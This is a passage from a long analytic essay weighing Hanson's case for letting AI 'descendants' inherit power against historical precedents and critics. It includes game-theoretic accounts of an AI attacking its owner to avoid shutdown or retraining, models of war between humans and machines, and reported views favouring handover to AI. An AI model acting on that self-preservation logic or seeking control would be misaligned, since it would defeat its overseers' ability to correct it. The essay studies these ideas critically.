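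When money runs short, governments more often cut pensions than abolish them. Greece reduced pensions repeatedly after 2010, some by around 40 per cent. When Detroit went bankrupt in 2013, most of its civilian retirees lost 4.5 per cent of their pensions and all future increases for inflation. Some of the city's lenders recovered less than a fifth of what it owed them. Pensioners vote and attract sympathy, so they can do better than creditors with equally good contracts.

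Inflation can erode savings without anyone breaking a contract. At 5 per cent a year, it cuts the purchasing power of a fixed pension by 62 per cent over twenty years. Germany's hyperinflation of 1923 wiped out savings in cash and government bonds, and Russian prices rose about 26-fold in 1992. Governments have also taken assets directly, as Argentina did in 2008 when it took over private pension funds worth almost $30 billion and moved their members into the state scheme.

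These cases count against the idea that breaking promises to the old would make contract law collapse. In 1933 the US Congress cancelled contract clauses that promised repayment in gold, and the government then devalued the dollar by about 40 per cent against gold. American businesses kept signing contracts. Lenders charged Argentina higher interest because of its reputation, but its people still rented flats and bought cars on credit. Fear of a general collapse may discourage the young from taking everything the old have, but it does little to stop them from taking a third of it.

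The evidence for Hanson's mechanism is better where the victims had close business ties with other people. A footnote in Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) quotes a historian on the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Anyone who had lent money to an arrested merchant couldn't get it back. Foreign merchants therefore became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, including those the Inquisition had left alone.

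Law, contracts and mutual need did not protect Jewish Germans in the 1930s. The Nazi state stripped them of most of their property, even though many were deeply involved in the country's commerce. Other Germans went on paying their rents and mortgages. The regime had marked its victims so clearly that most of their neighbours didn't expect to be next. Machines could tell humans from machines at least as easily.

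### Treaties with weaker peoples

Treaties between stronger and weaker peoples resemble the gap in power that worried Chalmers more closely than pensions do. Many of them date from the growth transition that brought industry. The United States ratified about 370 treaties with Native nations between 1778 and 1871 and broke a great many of them. The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie set aside the Black Hills of Dakota for the Sioux. Prospectors confirmed gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877.

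In 1903 the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override treaties with Native American tribes on its own authority. The same court protected railway companies and their bondholders, and American finance flourished. Hanson's argument depends on machines avoiding almost exactly this kind of two-tier law, yet it was stable in the United States for decades.

The treaties still had some value. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million to the Sioux, most of it interest. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land. In 2020 the Court held that a large part of eastern Oklahoma was still a Creek reservation, because Congress had never clearly abolished it. A legal claim can survive for generations and become useful again when the stronger side grows more sympathetic, though by then it is too late to help the people who first held it.

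Weaker peoples got better terms when fighting them looked risky. Britain signed a treaty with the Māori of New Zealand in 1840 but made none with Aboriginal Australians. Quillette's *Why Britain Signed a Treaty with the Māori* (2025), which follows the historian Bain Attwood, connects the difference to Māori political organisation, British views of the military risk, and a policy that was more pragmatic than principled. If so, the treaty reflected Māori strength in 1840 and couldn't make up for a later loss of that strength.

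The treaty promised that the Māori would keep their lands for as long as they wished. In 1860 they still owned about 80 per cent of the North Island, but by 1910 they owned about a quarter. The government confiscated some of the land after the wars of the 1860s, but the Māori lost far more through legal sales. In the Māori view, people belonged to the land. Salmond (2022) explains in *Tiriti and Democracy, Part 6* that officials surveyed the land and divided it into blocks with lists of owners, which turned it into something people could buy. Once a court had named individual owners, buyers could deal with them one at a time, and the costs of surveys and hearings pushed many into selling.

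Colonial courts enforced property law, but settlers decided what counted as property. In New Zealand, Māori and settlers came under the same law, and Māori still lost most of their land. Hanson expects a shared law to protect humans because machines will rely on it too, but humans could lose property in a similar way if machines wrote the rules and most people needed a machine to understand them.

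### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could also lose their protection without anyone seizing anything. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because governments and markets need people to function. About 60 per cent of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy.

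States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need did much to produce public schools and wider political rights, since governments wanted skilled workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator has to employ police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines did the work, produced the taxable profits and staffed the security forces, a government would lose much less by neglecting its people.

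The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people's work. Such states tend to be less accountable because they can buy the loyalty of the groups whose support they need and don't depend on anyone else for money.

People could lose power to machines without any machine rebelling. A company might replace its staff, a ministry might automate its benefits office and an army might buy drones, each for sensible reasons and with AI systems that do exactly what their owners want. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who refuse to lose out to competitors. They also doubt that one institution can make up for the failure of another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages but leaves people dependent on a state that doesn't need them.

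People could end up poor in a booming economy. Suppose a household spends half its income on housing, food and energy. If its income triples while competition from machines makes those things ten times as expensive, its old way of life will cost five and a half times its former income, and it won't be able to afford it. Households that own land or power stations would gain from the higher prices. Hanson's advice to own assets is therefore good for people who can follow it, but a great many people own almost nothing.

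The historical part of the argument is open to doubt, because rulers don't always treat the people they need well. The Black Death made labour scarce in the fourteenth century, and wages rose across much of western Europe, but landlords in eastern Europe later tightened serfdom. Plantation owners needed their slaves and still treated them brutally. Workers seem to benefit from being needed mainly when they can also leave, organise or fight.

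States also look after many people they don't need, including the retired and the severely disabled. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one while building a public fund worth roughly two trillion dollars. Qatar is not a democracy, but it gives its citizens generous benefits. Most residents, however, are migrant workers, who get much less. These examples suggest that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, and that it helps to have them in place before a country becomes rich. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and army, so it doesn't show how a state would behave if it didn't need its people.

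Another possible reply is that people would have capable AI systems of their own. If those systems served them faithfully, they could warn people that they were losing influence, explain complicated laws and help large groups act together. This would remove some of the confusion that Kulveit and colleagues expect, but companies and countries would still be under pressure to keep up with their rivals, because people can understand a race and still be afraid to drop out.

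*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions a different assumption, that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. Making advanced chips takes a stable society with working supply chains, so a country with failing institutions might not be able to keep making them. That would be a reason to doubt the smooth decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but not a reassuring one, since the interruption might be a collapse.

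### Rights for AI as a way to keep the peace

Hanson's argument assumes that machines will want to preserve property law, but today they cannot own anything. Assadi points out that AIs with property would have something to lose in a revolt. Salib and Goldstein develop this idea into a detailed proposal. (There is also a moral case for giving AI systems more freedom, which they set aside here.)

Salib and Goldstein start with an AI system that has somewhat different goals from ours, can plan strategically and is strong enough to be dangerous. Its owner will want to shut it down or retrain it, because a system that shares more of the owner's goals would be worth more, and the AI will want to prevent this. They score the possible outcomes. If each side leaves the other alone, both get 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.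 This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side scores higher by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, since it already expects to be shut down. A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other wouldn't help either, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough. Such a right would burden humans and give them little in return, so AIs would suspect that humans planned to withdraw it.

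They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. An AI might then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In their example, each such trade gives each side 3 points, and trading can continue as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001 points, more than it could have won by attacking. Peace becomes the better choice for both if each expects the other to choose it too.

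This calculation ignores that people, and perhaps machines, prefer to have things sooner. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that allowing for this would generally just mean more trades were needed, but if trades are too infrequent, no number of them is enough. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a prize of 5,000 now is worth as much as 250 a year for ever, so the two sides would need more than 83 trades every year. In an economy that doubled every three months, investors could earn about 1,500 per cent a year. The benefits of later trades would then be worth much less today, unless those benefits grew about as fast as the economy.

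People would also have to keep producing something machines would pay for. For this, Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI whose chips were always busy with valuable work might pay people to maintain its buildings.

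They admit that this works only if people don't use up whatever machines are short of. If chips are scarce, people are good workers to hire because they don't run on chips. If energy is scarce, machines might prefer to take the energy that keeps people alive. The average American uses about nine kilowatts, counting heating, transport and industry, enough to run several of today's most powerful AI chips. Comparative advantage also guarantees only that some trade would benefit both sides, not that the wage would cover food and rent.

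Changes in power make bargains harder to keep. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard theory of war to AI. Fighting destroys things, so both sides should prefer a peaceful division to a war. If each has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of everything, each can expect 40 per cent of the original total from fighting, and both do better under any division that gives each more than that. But this reasoning fails if one side is rapidly getting stronger, because the other can't trust it to accept the same division later.

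Suppose that humans and machines divide 100 units of output this year and another 100 next year. A war in either year would destroy a fifth of the output from then on and give the winner the rest. Humans have a 70 per cent chance of winning this year, but only a 10 per cent chance next year. If they fight now, they can expect 112 units over the two years. If they wait, the machines could offer them as little as 8 next year, since that is all they could expect from fighting then. Even if the machines gave them all 100 units this year, the humans would end up with only 108. They would do better to attack now, and the machines, knowing this, might attack first.

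Parents also face children who grow stronger every year, but they don't attack them, largely because parents love their children and can count on some support in old age. Goldstein's theory leaves out affection, which seems right for machines that have none. He suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, measuring them more carefully and possibly letting AI systems take part in democratic politics. He also says the theory stops applying when the gap in power becomes extreme, since people don't bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill.

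The most obvious objection to the rights proposal is that it would help machines cross that gap. AIs with property could buy chips, weapons and political influence, then abandon trade once they no longer needed it. Salib and Goldstein reply that AIs of moderate power would attack anyway if they had no rights, so in the worst case rights would postpone the war. That reply depends on their assumption that both sides would otherwise want to attack. If developers could make AIs that accept being shut down, or could avoid building dangerous ones, granting rights early would give up an advantage for little in return. Salib and Goldstein agree that a ban on building such systems might be wise if feasible, but they doubt that it is.

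There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. All of these cases also involve human groups, and no group was so far ahead of the other that it could do without the other's goods or ignore the damage the other could do in a war.

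Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs the right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to keep their activities private, because they think such rights would make humans less safe. These limits are sensible, since each of those rights could quickly change the balance of power. But human authorities would have to enforce these limits against systems that can own companies and hire lawyers, and enforcement would be hardest just when AIs had become strong enough for the limits to matter.

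## Whether accepting change in human descendants means accepting it in machines

Few parents would forbid a grown child to learn new skills, have children or keep a private diary, yet Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems roughly equivalent freedoms. Hanson thinks anyone who treats human descendants and AI systems so differently owes an explanation. This is a moral claim, and his forecast about how power will pass to machines doesn't establish it.

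### From a forecast to a moral conclusion

The forecast is that machines will take power from people much as the young take it from the old, or as farmers took it from foragers in a growth transition. Someone can accept this forecast and still reject the moral conclusion that people shouldn't resist. Through most of history, close to half of all children died before adulthood. A forecaster in 1700 could have predicted correctly that many in the next generation would too, but doctors still had good reason to fight smallpox.

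In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a man who builds AI at one of the big labs and expects a superintelligence to rule people permanently. He told her that this wasn't his preferred outcome, but that it was much better than everyone dying.

Some people welcome the replacement of biological humans. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a Vox definition of "AI successionists" as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir. By this definition, they think it wrong to restrain machines, or even to align them with human values, and would hand over the world even if humans went extinct. Torres objects that the label leaves out people who also want our biological species to be replaced, but by transformed versions of themselves. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told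 his guests they were lucky to be the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, since they could upload their minds instead.

Nobody has good figures on how common such views are. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handing control to an AI, which need not mean human extinction. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay. Williams also reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has denied that he or the company supports a handover, but argues that Amodei's writing suggests otherwise.

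Hanson needs a further premise about what is good or fair to get from his forecast to his conclusion. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he suggests that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had foreseen them, and that progress happened partly because they didn't. This assumes the changes were good, and people today are not neutral judges of that because those changes produced them. He relies more on a premise about consistency.

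### The charge of partiality

Hanson's consistency argument goes roughly like this:

1. Our grandchildren and their descendants will probably hold values we would dislike, and will have the power to act on them.
2. We don't think this entitles us to fix their values in advance.
3. AI systems will also be powerful descendants with unfamiliar values.
4. No morally important difference separates them from human descendants.
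5. So if we try to fix only the machines' values, we are being partial to our own kind.

The second premise is true only up to a point. Parents teach their children right from wrong, and states require them to attend school. Hanson himself says that parents have long tried to imprint their values on their children, with modest success. Developers could try at least as hard to imprint values on machines without being inconsistent. People also tolerate strange values in their grandchildren partly because they expect those values to stay within limits. If a fertility clinic could tell that an embryo would grow up to murder its family, few parents would feel obliged to choose it.

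The argument also shows at most that the two attitudes are inconsistent, not which one to give up. People could resolve the inconsistency by no longer trying to control machines' values, or by worrying much more about their grandchildren's.

Partiality is sometimes reasonable. Parents feed their own children first, and Mowshowitz openly holds machines to a stricter standard than grandchildren. Most people accept partiality more readily when deciding whom to help than when deciding whom to hurt. A company hurts a machine if it torments one that can suffer, but not if it declines to build one. Hanson's charge is therefore stronger against people who would mistreat AI systems than against people who would rather not create them.

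He also appeals to fair rules. In his Quillette essay on reasonable fears, he imagines AI systems slowly growing richer than people because they are more patient or more productive, until people live comfortably but no longer run civilisation. He observes that many critics would find this unacceptable even if the machines had earned their position under the rules that now decide which humans run things. Their objection is hard to reconcile with the belief that those rules are fair whoever wins. But people developed the rules for humans, who can't copy themselves. One vote per person works in a city of a million voters because no candidate can quickly create another million, and an AI company might be able to.

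### What natural selection favours

In the "mind children" essay for Quillette, Hanson also argues that evolved creatures fear strange and powerful rivals who live alongside them but favour their descendants, even strange ones. He counts future AI systems as descendants, so he calls an instinct to fight them "a huge evolutionary mistake".

Under W. D. Hamilton's rule in biology, natural selection favours helping another individual when the benefit to them, multiplied by their relatedness to the helper, exceeds the helper's loss. Relatedness is one half for a child and zero for a random member of the population. An AI system has no DNA, so genes that made people sacrifice themselves for it wouldn't spread unless the AI helped their relatives in return.

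Hanson would answer that we should count culture as well as DNA. But relatedness in Hamilton's rule measures resemblance above the population average, and a language model that has learned from nearly everyone's writing may resemble any other person as much as it resembles you. In this technical sense it is nobody's relative in particular, so selection between people does not particularly favor those who support it.

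*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) argues that Hanson confuses several kinds of inheritance. A person carries DNA, ideas and gut bacteria, which pass to others by different routes and can have conflicting interests. Machines will inherit our ideas but not our DNA. The paper argues that people who protest are defending one lineage against competition from another, and that this is not an evolutionary mistake.

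Hanson defends his broad use of the word in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, he counts those pebbles as literally your descendants, though not valuable ones, because they share few features with you and soon stop. He also counts novels and computer viruses. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more from us, most need our support, do least harm to our other descendants, and seem likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AI to do well by these standards. But many people fear that AI might kill their human descendants, so they would dispute that it meets the condition about harm.

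Even if selection did favour supporting machines, it wouldn't follow that we ought to support them. When a male lion takes over a pride, he often kills the cubs, which makes their mothers ready to mate sooner. Selection favours this behaviour, but nobody thinks it shows how stepfathers should act. People also use contraception without feeling guilty about passing on fewer genes. One reader objected that Hanson had stretched a word to cover both humans and machines without showing why anyone should care about having AI descendants.

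An essay in The New Atlantis describes how a person can accept that facts about evolution don't create duties and still value traits that evolution gave us, such as altruism. By this reasoning, love of grandchildren would matter because we value it on reflection, whatever produced it. But most people love particular grandchildren, and they may decide on reflection that this love doesn't extend to machines.

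A more modest version of Hanson's argument avoids the problem. The instinctive fear of strangers evolved for rivals who already exist and could easily misfire with AI, so people who oppose AI only because of that fear should trust it less. This argument doesn't answer someone who fears AI because of how developers train it.

### Carlsmith's dilemma

Modern people are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't manage to fix their descendants' values permanently, and Hanson takes this as a lesson about our own descendants. Carlsmith replies that our gladness is a poor test, because nearly anyone is glad that the process that created them didn't create someone with different values. If we carelessly filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would also be glad we hadn't interfered.

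He asks instead whether the Greeks would be glad on reflection. Either answer makes trouble for Hanson.

One reason to accept change in human descendants is that they may come to hold values we would endorse if we understood more. In Carlsmith's example, Aristotle would have made a mistake by his own standards if he had somehow prevented the abolition of slavery. In cases like this, leaving later generations free worked well because they learned something. This is a good reason to leave human descendants room to learn, and machines too if they would learn in the same way, but it gives no reason to think machines would. Hanson can't easily use this argument, because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed.

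If the Greeks would instead be horrified even on reflection, then they got a future they had good reason to prevent, and we should expect the same if we follow their example. Anyone who cares whether the future is worth having would then want *more* control over how human values change.

His best reply may be that people can value their descendants' freedom for its own sake. A devout mother might hate her son's atheism and still be glad, after long thought, that she never forced him to pray. This would also explain why Carlsmith still feels uncomfortable about controlling future people, even when he supposes that they would otherwise create a world he considers worthless. But the mother would call the police if her son planned to kill his sister, and most fears about AI concern behaviour of that kind.

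Carlsmith's dilemma is about whether the long-run future will be any good. People alive today also have a claim not to be killed, and that claim doesn't depend on whose values are better.

### The power to choose values

Hanson's strongest reason for restraint is his fear of those who would control values. In his reposted 2012 comment, he defines "value totalitarians" as central powers that try to prevent unwanted value changes by controlling everything related to values in detail. He writes that, just as political totalitarians sacrifice economic growth to stay in control, value totalitarians want the world to hold back its growing capacity until they are sure of total control over values.

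Part of his objection concerns the descendants themselves. We teach values to children, but most of us are revolted by the thought of children so committed to a teaching that they can no longer question it. He also objects to the global power that such control would need.

Carlsmith answers the complaint about brainwashing with an imaginary case. A boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. You divert it towards another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. You haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith adds that people who steer the future this way can leave room for moral progress they would endorse on reflection, rather than fixing their present opinions forever.

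The reply works best for beings that don't exist yet, but developers also retrain existing models, and it's unclear whether retraining changes a being's mind or replaces that being with another. A reader of Hanson's 2025 review quoted Maarten Boudry, who observes that dog breeders ruthlessly select against aggression and that AI companies now select for friendliness. Few people think gentle dogs have been brainwashed, but breeders do seem to wrong dogs by producing them with faces too flat for easy breathing. So choosing what to create can be wrong even when it changes nobody's mind.

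Deliberately creating a mind that loves servitude could be bad even if it isn't brainwashing. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that matter morally in their own right, it will be extremely hard to avoid mistreating them while also keeping them from threatening us. This is a reason to be slow to create such systems at all, but it doesn't support setting them free and hoping they won't threaten us.

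Carlsmith's boulder case doesn't answer Hanson's worry about global power, since anyone who could divert every boulder in the world would be frighteningly powerful. How much power people need depends on what they want to enforce. A building code forbids houses likely to collapse but doesn't dictate their style, and governments could similarly forbid AI systems likely to kill people without prescribing the rest of their values. But a bad house kills only a few people. If one bad AI could kill everyone, even this minimal rule would have to bind every developer in the world, so Hanson is right that it would take a great deal of enforcement.

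### Children or companies

Much of the sympathy for AI descendants comes from picturing them as children. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that comparing AI systems to companies would be just as accurate. Instead of automated children spreading through the universe and inventing strange new art, people could equally imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through it and maximising something like profit, and hardly anyone would feel obliged to give the galaxy to such a company.

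Katja Grace raised a similar worry in one of the conversations that Lantz paraphrases. When Hanson asked her for an example of a troubling change in values, she suggested AI systems that just want to make profit. Hanson replied that people already want to make profit. But most people want it for something else, such as a house or a holiday, and they also want friends. Grace was worried about what would be left if those other wants disappeared.

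*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)*, a 2023 essay written partly with language models, points out weaknesses in comparing AI systems to either children or companies. Children share our biology, and we have long experience of how they turn out, whereas developers can copy an AI system at will. Companies operate under laws that a state can enforce, and they have no experiences, while some AI systems might. Neither comparison settles what we owe to machines, but the example of companies shows that something can come from us, speak our language and follow our rules without having any goals we would be glad to see it achieve.

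Christiano also distinguishes between being able to suffer and having goals worth achieving. A machine could deserve kindness and still be a terrible choice to run the world. He thinks its goals matter most for the long-run future.

He is open in principle to strange successors. In a thought experiment, he imagines simulating the evolution of a whole civilisation, testing whether its members are "nice", and giving them control of our world only if they pass. Being nice includes being willing to do the same for some other civilisation. He considers an unaligned but good successor a plausible plan B if alignment proves too difficult. He would still prefer aligned AI, because it would leave people free to think longer before doing anything irreversible. Parents don't test their children like this before letting them inherit the world, but they know far more about children than anyone knows about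 new kinds of mind.

### Barnett and his critics

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI company, is much more willing to trust machines that don't share our preferences. He says he would happily give them some control of the future, as he would give it to human children whose values differ from his. He expects such systems to be conscious, and to share many of our moral concepts because they learn from human writing. He also expects them to seek legal rights and to trade with us rather than overthrow governments. He thinks preferring human values to AI values is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view.

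This leads him to resist Christiano's picture of the soulless company. He doesn't think a person's desire for a luxury watch is much nobler than a machine's desire for a paperclip. If the machine is conscious, getting the paperclip could be good for it. He therefore thinks alignment might be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible regardless of who has it.

In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that the same kind of reasoning might lead utilitarians at AI companies to risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful machines. Barnett doesn't go that far. He also gives weight to people alive today, which makes alignment clearly worthwhile, and thinks extinction would be terrible mainly because it would kill everyone living at the time. But he gives little weight to preserving the human species as such, so he sees a much weaker case for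 delaying AI.

Perhaps 40 million people a year die of causes linked to ageing. If advanced AI would cure ageing as soon as it arrived, about that many people would die for each year it was delayed. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 82 million of the 8.2 billion people alive. Counting only these deaths, that reduction would offset about two years of delay. Someone who also cares about future generations, or about humanity continuing, could accept a far longer delay.

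On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who works on AI alignment challenged Barnett's comparison with children. The commenter agreed that future humans who glorified war and thought it their duty to enslave their enemies would be bad too, but expected future humans' values to be closer to their own than an unaligned AI's, because they share much more background with future humans. These values needn't be in our genes, since some might suit many human cultures and still be useless in a culture of machines.

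Barnett replied that the same reasoning would count against genetically engineered people, uploaded minds and intelligent aliens who came to live on Earth. The commenter was fairly relaxed about engineered people and uploads, since they would probably keep similar values. The commenter found the aliens more worrying than human-level AI, because we would have less control over them, but less worrying than unaligned AI in general, because the aliens wouldn't be superintelligent.

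These answers are a good reply to the charge of partiality. The commenter judges beings by how likely they are to share the commenter's values, and by how much harm they could do if they didn't, rather than by whether they are human. For example, the commenter trusts an uploaded mind, which has no body and runs on silicon, more than an alien made of flesh. Someone who applies this standard to every kind of descendant can accept a great deal of change in their grandchildren and very little in machines, provided they are right about the odds.

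Barnett could be right that these odds are better than the commenter thinks, but the comparison with children supports sharing power gradually rather than handing it over all at once. Children spend about eighteen years under supervision before they can vote. Each then gets one vote and shares power for decades with older people who can outvote them. A society that treated machines like children would give them a little power at a time and watch how they used it.
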